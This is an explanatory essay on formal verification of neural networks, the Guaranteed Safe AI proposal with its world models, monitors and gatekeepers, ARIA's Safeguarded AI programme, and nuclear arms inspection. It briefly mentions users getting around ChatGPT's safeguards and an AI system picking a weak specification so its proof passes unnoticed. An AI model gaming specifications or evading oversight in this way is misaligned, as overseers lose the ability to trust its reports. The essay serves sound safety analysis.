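Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One set of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way got 84% to 85% of test images right. α,β-CROWN could certify 60% to 66% of the images as both correctly classified and robust when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Versions trained for changes of up to 8 steps, which are still small to the eye, got only 57% to 58% right, with 35% certified.

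The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The proposers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A proof covers every point in the box, but it does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or rewordings that fall outside the box. A counterexample, meanwhile, may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. These are validation problems, which a better verifier would not solve.

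Verifiers are software and have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the thirteen tools. One unfinished tool accounted for most of these errors, but the winner also made one. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but they mostly accept a claim of proof unless another tool refutes it. This matters for the vision transformers, where a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved. The proposers had warned that this set might not expose unsound verifiers, since it contained few known counterexamples. ACT's answers may be right, but it gave ten wrong ones elsewhere, so the winner's figure of 123 is safer.

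The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors, and its two developers built it in two months using an AI coding tool. Users need a reason to trust such a program other than confidence in its programmers. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. That checker would play a role similar to the small trusted core of a proof assistant.

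Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round when they run a network. A proof about x + 1 can fail for a similar reason on a machine with 32-bit integers. Two correct programs may round differently and disagree about an input close to the boundary between two classes. For 2026 the organisers fixed one version of the software that runs the networks and used it to judge all counterexamples. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the software.

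### Compact proofs about small transformers

Local robustness concerns inputs close to chosen ones. Some researchers have instead tried to prove how well a model performs across all its inputs, by first working out how it does its task. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with 8,320 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

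There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run the models on all of them. This is a proof by cases, and it gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. However, it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model, and adding a fifth number to the input would multiply that by at least 64. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs, so they examined the weights. They found that the models give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

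They used this structure to show that if a model is right on certain simple sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that mix them. The resulting proof needs only about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. That allows for errors on nearly 800,000 inputs, many more than the models make. Proofs with about 2 million operations relied more heavily on the explanation. The best guarantee among them was an accuracy of about 70%, and some of the shorter proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

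The loss has the same source as in the interval example. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too long. Finding the lowest value of each term separately is quick, but y can then take different values in f and g. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the part of g that depends mainly on y into the first term. Without that step, the guarantee in one of their proofs fell from 70% to 35%.

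Gross and colleagues could not remove all such errors. When they approximated several of a model's matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. In practice the errors mostly do not reinforce one another, but a proof has to include a reason why, and they suspect that often no short reason exists.

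Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock face. One published explanation of these networks was too incomplete to give a useful guarantee, but their own more detailed explanation gave useful bounds for a majority of the trained models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model, because an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple explanation should give a short proof. Grading explanations seems to be what the method is good for at present.

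Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this for a language model using a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the model's internal activity at many layers with one common set of features. The proof bounds the gap between this description and the real activity, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the bound by up to the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference, then adds its own error. If the factor were 2 at every layer, a gap of 0.01 could exceed 10 after ten layers. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within single layers of one type but useless for the model as a whole.

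### The distance to a frontier language model

Leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but some openly released language models have about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16, 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers, and 120 million times as many as the models that pick the largest of four numbers.

This gap may narrow. The largest network in these contests has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, although the properties are not comparable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the main proof methods so far work only on small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

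*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a check on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The check was whether the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt shift slightly, by up to 0.002. The method certified this for 40% of 50 samples. This is not a proof, because the method relied on a safety margin that the researchers had checked by sampling. Such a shift also does not correspond to rewording the prompt, because each token has its own fixed list of numbers and the values between those lists represent no text.

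Some researchers have weakened the claim to suit large models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a rigorous limit on the probability of a harmful response, a guarantee closer to statistical testing. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) covers guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. It reports counterexamples to the strict specification. It also certifies 80% probabilistic coverage for a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

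A proof that a frontier model never helps anyone build a biological weapon would have to cover every prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10^37 prompts of eight tokens, and real conversations run to thousands of tokens. A robustness proof about one image covers far more cases than there are eight-token prompts, so the number of prompts does not by itself make a proof impossible. But a robustness proof only has to rule out a change of label, which a computer can check by comparing two numbers. No such check exists for dangerous help, which depends partly on the user and their equipment. The proof would therefore need a mathematical description of part of the world as well as of the network.

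## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A proof about a neural network normally concerns its outputs, but people mostly worry about the effects of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes including a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world in the proof. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

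"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A failure rate estimated from tests also depends on conditions staying the same. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, unless other drivers start behaving more aggressively around it. (Even if conditions stay the same, the inference is weak, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.) The paper recommends that AI development follow the example of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory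 later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model predicts the effects of anything the AI system might do, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In the paper's notation, π is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as 0.999999 to 1.

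The world model returns a set of distributions so that its builders can leave some probabilities unspecified. For a pedestrian, they could allow every physically possible movement without stating how likely each one is. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever of these movements the pedestrian makes. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many possibilities rather than too few. Interval arithmetic does the same for the numbers inside a network, giving each one a range that may be wider than necessary.

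The paper grades the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model (0), or a black-box simulator trained on data (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws (4), or no model because the specification covers all possible worlds (5) |
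| Specification (0–7) | None (0), or the opinion of human judges (1) | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3) | A complete encoding of everything people might want (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc tests (1) or a standard set of tests (2) | Automated search for failures (4–5), or sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9), or one with a proof that people can read (10) |

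Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees, and they reject ordinary testing as insufficient. But their definition accepts a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance". An asymptotic guarantee means that an estimate would eventually become correct with unlimited computing time, but it does not limit how wrong the estimate is today. The grades are also independent, so a flawless level 10 proof could be relative to a level 1 simulator that nobody understands. Stating the three grades would be more informative than calling a system "guaranteed safe".

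### A controller for a heated tank

The proposal works best on something like a chemical tank that must never go above 100°C. Suppose a small neural network reads a thermometer once a minute and decides whether the heater should be on for the next minute. The engineers build three assumptions into their world model: the tank heats up by at most 3 degrees in a minute with the heater on, it never heats up with the heater off, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree.

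The first step is to prove that the network switches the heater off at every reading of 95 or more. Existing verifiers could handle this, because it is a simple property of a network with one input. The next step is to prove an invariant, that the tank stays below 99 degrees. Suppose it is below 99 at the start of some minute. If the heater comes on, the reading was below 95, so the tank's actual temperature was below 96 and will stay below 99. If the heater is off, the tank gets no hotter. A tank that starts below 99 therefore never reaches 100. This formal proof is short enough to qualify for level 10.

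Everything else is empirical. The limits of 3 degrees and 1 degree came from measurements, and the choice of 100 degrees is a chemist's judgment, which validation has to check. If a fault makes the tank heat up by 5 degrees a minute, it can go from just under 96 degrees to almost 101 even though the theorem is still true. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers build by hand at level 4 or 5. That seems generous for this model, because its crucial numbers are measurements, and level 3 would fit it better.

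The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal includes a way to account for doubts about the model in the final probability. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step a minute and ε at one in a million, that lower bound is only about 59% over a year. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about one in 52 million, or roughly one error in a century of operation. Nobody can prove a value for ε. It has to come from experience with the kind of system being modelled, so the final probability is an empirical estimate even though much of the work was proof.

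For this reason the proposal also recommends a monitor, which compares the real plant with the model, and a trustworthy backup controller that can take over. Measurement error limits what the monitor can detect. The thermometer may be off by 1 degree at each reading, so a permissible rise of 3 degrees can look like 5, and only an apparent rise of more than 5 degrees shows for certain that the model is wrong.

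### A general assistant

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The effects of each answer depend on who reads it, as with help on biological weapons.

The world model could predict what users will do. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, and they point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Alternatively, the model could allow users to do anything, as with the pedestrian. That would be sound but useless, because the verifier would have to reject every answer, including a refusal, since some imaginable user does something terrible after each one. Comparing each answer with what would have happened without it doesn't avoid the problem, because that also requires predicting the user.

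Changing the specification causes other difficulties. A rule against advice that the system "believes" to be harmful requires reliably reading beliefs out of a network, which is difficult when the network is a black box. A measurable proxy, such as a list of forbidden topics, would be easier to check, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. People also disagree about borderline cases of "harm".

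One of the paper's co-authors has since conceded this case in a reply to critics, writing that natural language is too open a domain for guaranteed safety to be a promising way to build safe chatbots. The approach suits areas that are scientifically well understood and depend little on individual human choices, such as electrical grids and supply chains. A frontier model could still be useful there behind a gatekeeper that lets through only outputs that pass verification. For example, the model might design the tank's controller, and engineers would then have to prove properties of the controller but not of the model.

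### The objections and the reply

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds are two of the most substantial critics. Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, says he likes formal verification but objects to overclaiming. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle. The results on neural networks support this, but the reply that the proposal does not depend on proofs about a model's weights is correct. The gatekeeper has to check the controller or program that the model produced, which can be small.

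The more serious objection, raised by Hatfield-Dodds, is that someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly which threats are worrying and why. Dickson makes a similar point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

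The reply's main answer, that a world model can be sound without being exact, is right. The engineers need to know only that the tank won't heat up faster than 3 degrees a minute, not its exact rate. Hatfield-Dodds later described the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible as "risible". That seems too strong for tanks and aircraft, where engineers already use such models, but about right for models of a chatbot's users. But an approximate model still has to be correct within its limits, and the evidence for that comes from outside the proof, so the difficulty has indeed moved.

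Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, as seL4's published list of assumptions showed. They argue less convincingly that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system's knowledge may be stored in weights that nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out all of them.

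For DNA synthesis machines, Dickson takes the proposal to require predicting whether a new virus would harm people, and argues that this means simulating a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has around 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". According to the reply, it would be enough to check whether any protein encoded by the virus can help it enter a human cell, which involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Some useful gene therapies would also fail this check.

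The reply is right about whole-body simulation, but its check covers only one route to harm. A sequence could also encode a toxin or damage crops. The reply acknowledges that the full scheme is too hard for current science. The confusion comes partly from the original paper, which suggests both a machine that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" and an AI agent that verifies a sequence's risk of harmful applications. If the pathogens are on a list, the machine mostly requires correct software and secure hardware, while verifying a sequence's risk requires understanding much of biology.

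Dickson's last objection is that even if a certificate contains a correct proof about a synthesis machine, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the proof describes the actual machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. A customer using a chatbot on a remote server cannot inspect anything. The reply suggests using cryptographic methods and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a system. These might work, but people would have to build and trust them too, and Dickson's argument seems stronger for now.

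Hatfield-Dodds has also complained that a monitor would be pointless if its builders believed they had a guarantee. This is unfair to the proposal, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But the complaint is reasonable as an objection to the word "guaranteed", which most people would not expect to come with a condition.

### Cheap proofs and the remaining work

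Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that strong proofs required scarce experts, and correctly expected AI to take over much of the work. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. AI is also writing proofs about software that people use. Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem on its proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries, and the work exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

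A famous conjecture is an unusually convenient target for proof, however, because mathematicians already agree on what it states and it needs no world model. With software, somebody has to decide what to prove, and this is easy to get wrong even in simple cases. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This specification is clear, but it does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

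The proofs about the messaging software Signal show how people and AI now divide the work. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an AI agent under human guidance to write the specifications, then left a team of agents to find proofs on their own. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. People must trust 26,000 lines, which is less than half a percent of the total but about three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code.

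If AI writes the specification without such guidance, the result means less. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model translate a codebase into formal languages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that this does not establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a verification company, so they have some interest in concluding that experts are still necessary, but the logic is sound. An AI system that chooses its own specification can make the task easier by choosing a weak one, and the proof checker would not detect this.

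Modelling the physical world is harder still, and better prediction may not be enough. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that AI developers usually train world models to predict what is likely to happen. A world model for driving may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer also needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and at what point the car's operating assumptions stop holding. These are questions about cause and effect, and the learned model often doesn't contain the answers.

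Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, and that major help with the whole task would come only with superintelligence, if at all. The reply predicted that AI assistants would draft models and find gaps in them while human experts kept control. So far the evidence supports Dickson's distinction between proofs and modeling more than his timetable. AI systems already draft formal models of software and may soon do the same for factories, but someone still has to measure physical quantities such as how fast a tank heats up.

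### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to develop modelling languages and software tools, train specialised AI to use them, and apply the results to real systems. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announced nine application teams to develop quantitative safety guarantees.

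ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the training of specialised AI, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls a physical process, but let existing projects finish. It made cybersecurity its main target instead. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers disproved. Hatfield-Dodds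 had made a related point about restricting AI to verified tools, arguing that they would struggle to compete with general systems and that anyone could turn them into agents with a few lines of code.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives up some of the original political ambition. The first thesis aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and wants the programme to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that help people examine them. The thesis also lists, as a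 problem that needs further work, Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system in question.

By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The teams are to work in eight-week sprints, and independent specialists will attack the results of each sprint. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result of the theory work as a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Several theory projects have closed, and others are still active.

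Software is a sensible choice for a programme with about a year left. A world model for software can often be limited to the processor and what an attacker can do, which are easier to describe than a power grid. But for the same reason, success would reveal little about the harder part of the 2024 proposal. The physical application that ARIA highlights is pharmaceutical supply chains. A team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains operate, and ARIA reports that it is still working with industrial partners to build and test its systems. Hatfield-Dodds had called the whole proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project, but ARIA has yet to provide one for AI that controls a physical process under a quantitative guarantee.

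## Inspecting nuclear arsenals and nuclear material

A government that breaks an arms agreement will usually try to hide the violation, a problem engineers don't face when they check a microprocessor for defects. Compliance verification has to work even when the inspected party controls most of the evidence. States have the most experience of this with nuclear weapons. Inspectors have counted the missiles of the nuclear powers, and they also check that other countries' civil nuclear material is not used in bombs.

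### Collecting data and judging compliance

A dispute over Soviet nuclear tests shows why it helps to separate data from judgment. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. American seismographs recorded the Soviet explosions, but analysts had to correct for geological differences between the Soviet test site and Nevada to estimate the explosions' power. In 1987, six US agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, and President Reagan broke the tie by alleging a "likely" violation. The two countries allowed measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister argues in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that politics had influenced the 1987 finding. He worked on the question for the State Department, which had opposed the finding, so his account is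 not neutral, but the later measurements support it.

Arms control specialists call the seismographs' role monitoring. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) defines monitoring as gathering information relevant to compliance, and verification as political leaders' judgment about compliance. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do about a violation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique of US policy, criticized officials for treating the ability to monitor as the ability to verify.

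Woolf's 2011 report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, adds a step between the two, in which analysts sort and compare the raw images and signals. They usually cannot remove all the uncertainty, so Woolf calls the evaluation that follows "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

The treaty serves as the specification, and if it is vague, compliance can't be verified however good the data are. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but the two governments never agreed on which warheads counted, and each simply declared a number. The limit also applied only on the last day of 2012, so, as Woolf points out, neither side could violate it before then.

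### Safeguards on nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find.

Much of this work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships out 790 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If a measurement finds only 107 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. If the plant can measure its receipts only to within 1%, that error alone could be up to 8 kg.

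The error could reach 8 kg, which the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives as one "significant quantity" of plutonium. This is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The threshold is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg in uranium with less than 20% of that isotope, which needs further enrichment before it is usable in a bomb. These figures may be less exact than they look. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

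Inspectors also need to notice a diversion before the state can finish a weapon. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days. Pure plutonium oxide takes one to three weeks, plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. These estimates assume that the state already has the necessary factories and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than reactor fuel.

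Inspectors can't measure everything every week, so they use seals and cameras to preserve what they learned on the last visit. If an inspector measures a container and seals it, an intact seal on the next visit is evidence that the contents are the same. The glossary lists ways a state might try to deceive inspectors, such as tampering with the equipment, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another site during the inspection. Simultaneous inspections at several sites would make borrowing harder, and measuring a random sample of items can expose dummies.

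### A worked sampling example

Suppose a store has 100 containers, each of which should hold 1.6 kg of plutonium. The state has secretly emptied five of them, which gives it 8 kg, and has filled them with something else. The inspectors have time to measure 20 containers and choose them at random. The chance that they miss all five fakes is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32.

The fraction 80/100 is the chance that a particular fake is among the 80 containers the inspectors don't measure. If it is, 79 of the other 99 containers also go unmeasured, so the next fake has a 79/99 chance of being missed too, and so on. The inspectors therefore have about a 68% chance of finding at least one fake. This is the detection probability, the chance that an inspection scheme would detect a violation of a given size.

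The chance of detection depends heavily on how many containers the state has falsified. If it had falsified ten, the same 20 measurements would have about a 90% chance of catching it, but with only one fake the chance would be 20%. To have a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need to measure 45 containers if there were five fakes and 95 if there were one. Inspectors therefore need something like the significant quantity to determine how many measurements are enough.

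The 68% figure also holds only if measuring a fake always exposes it. If the instrument misses half of the fakes it measures, the chance of detection drops to about 41%. A second visit with a fresh random sample would raise the original 68% to about 90%, provided the fakes were still there and the state could not predict which containers the inspectors would choose.

A government may decide not to cheat even if it has a fairly good chance of escaping detection, because the consequences of exposure could be severe. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable". The calculation gives the probability of detection but doesn't measure how much risk a government will accept.

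The most important assumption is that the list of 100 containers is complete. If the state keeps another five in a secret building, the inspectors could measure all 100 on the list and learn nothing about the other five.

### Iraq and the shift to completeness

Iraq, a member of the NPT, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after the Gulf War gave them far wider access. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that safeguards had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities.

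A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits no relevant material or activity. The agreements had always covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state declared it, but inspectors had few tools for finding undeclared material. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check completeness as well as correctness. It could introduce some of the measures under its existing powers. Others needed the consent of states, so in 1997 it approved a model agreement for them, called the Additional Protocol.

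States that accept the protocol must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, which the standard agreement leaves out of routine safeguards. Inspectors get multiple-entry visas and can visit places other than declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that the IAEA receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. It investigates suspicious sites much more often under the protocol because the political obstacles are lower.

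Inspectors cannot search a whole country, so they start by working out how the state could get enough material for a bomb. In one of the IAEA's examples, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors may need to detect only one of these steps, so the state has to hide them all. A secret programme is still possible, but it is harder to hide than if inspectors looked only for missing containers.

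If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with the protocol in force, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The conclusion goes further than the evidence strictly allows, because inspections can only "confirm" a declaration in Oreskes and colleagues' sense, which means supporting it to some degree. The agency acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims for "credible" assurance instead.

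The wording of the conclusion also depends on the agreement. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded in 2024 that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use. That can be true even though India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, because their agreements cover only specified items.

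South Africa's government cooperated when it gave up its nuclear weapons and invited inspectors in, but the inspectors still had to check that it had declared everything it had made. According to Mayhew and colleagues, South Africa granted access "any time, anywhere", which allowed the IAEA to reconstruct the country's past nuclear activities. Few governments would grant such access while they still had military secrets to protect.

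Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards where the protocol applies, whereas the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a programme that nobody has discovered. Outside help has also mattered. Ifft notes that a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment to the IAEA.

### Telling two Soviet missiles apart

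Even when inspectors are looking at the right object, they often cannot directly measure what the treaty limits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which came into force in June 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors could not see a missile's range, and firing one to measure it was impractical. The treaty text, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, also lists the banned types by name, so inspectors could concentrate on recognising them.

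The Soviet SS-20 was on the list. It had a range of 5,000 km, two stages and three warheads. The SS-25 was legal under the treaty and had a range of 10,500 km, three stages and one warhead. But the two missiles had physically similar first stages, and both travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The Soviet Union had assembled both at the same plant in Votkinsk. American officials worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

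The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live in Votkinsk and watch the plant's gates around the clock, though they could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to carry a banned missile, and use an imaging machine to measure the length and diameter of the canister's contents. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives the length of the second stage as 2.87 metres in the SS-20, whose range the treaty banned, and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, whose range it allowed. Inspectors could therefore tell the two apart by a difference of 20 centimetres. Eight times a year the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside.

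At missile bases, the inspectors measured neutrons instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how a team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base in the summer of 1989 and recorded the neutrons coming from each type of missile. The SS-20's three warheads gave a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister with these recordings. If the readings differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Otherwise, the missile passed. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever its readings.

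Both measurements worked because of specific features of these two missiles, and neither would have been reliable on its own. The neutron readings distinguished one warhead from three, so an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed. Inspectors could detect such a missile by using their right to open a canister at random, but this checked only a sample of the canisters.

For ten days in March 1990, the Soviet side refused to let missiles leaving Votkinsk go through the imaging machine, because it objected to American procedures. One of the inspectors recalled in The Moscow Times (2015) that the Soviets opened a canister instead. The team shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, which suggested a legal SS-25, but the Soviets still insisted that it leave without a scan. The US government later listed the refusal as a treaty violation. The refusal could violate the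 treaty even if every missile was legal, because the treaty gave the inspectors a right to the scan.

A more serious case came to light the same year, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile on the banned list. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said it had done so before the treaty came into force. The US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister points out that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany.

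Baker counts the INF system among those with no known major failures, but the inspections had not revealed the SS-23s, which casts some doubt on that description. Inspectors did confirm the destruction of the declared missiles, and the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles in all.

### Confirming what is and is not a warhead

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, gave each one a unique identifier, and notified each other when they moved one. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors arrived with a declaration of what should be at the site and checked whether it was correct.

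*New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) explains that inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects were non-nuclear. This prevented either side from lowering its warhead count by passing off a warhead as something harmless.

A treaty to dismantle warheads would require inspectors to make the opposite check, confirming that an object is a warhead and not, say, a lump of radioactive material in a warhead's casing. Ifft explains that they could measure the mass and age of the plutonium, or compare the object with a genuine warhead of the same type. But detailed measurements could reveal how the weapon works, which no nuclear power will allow.

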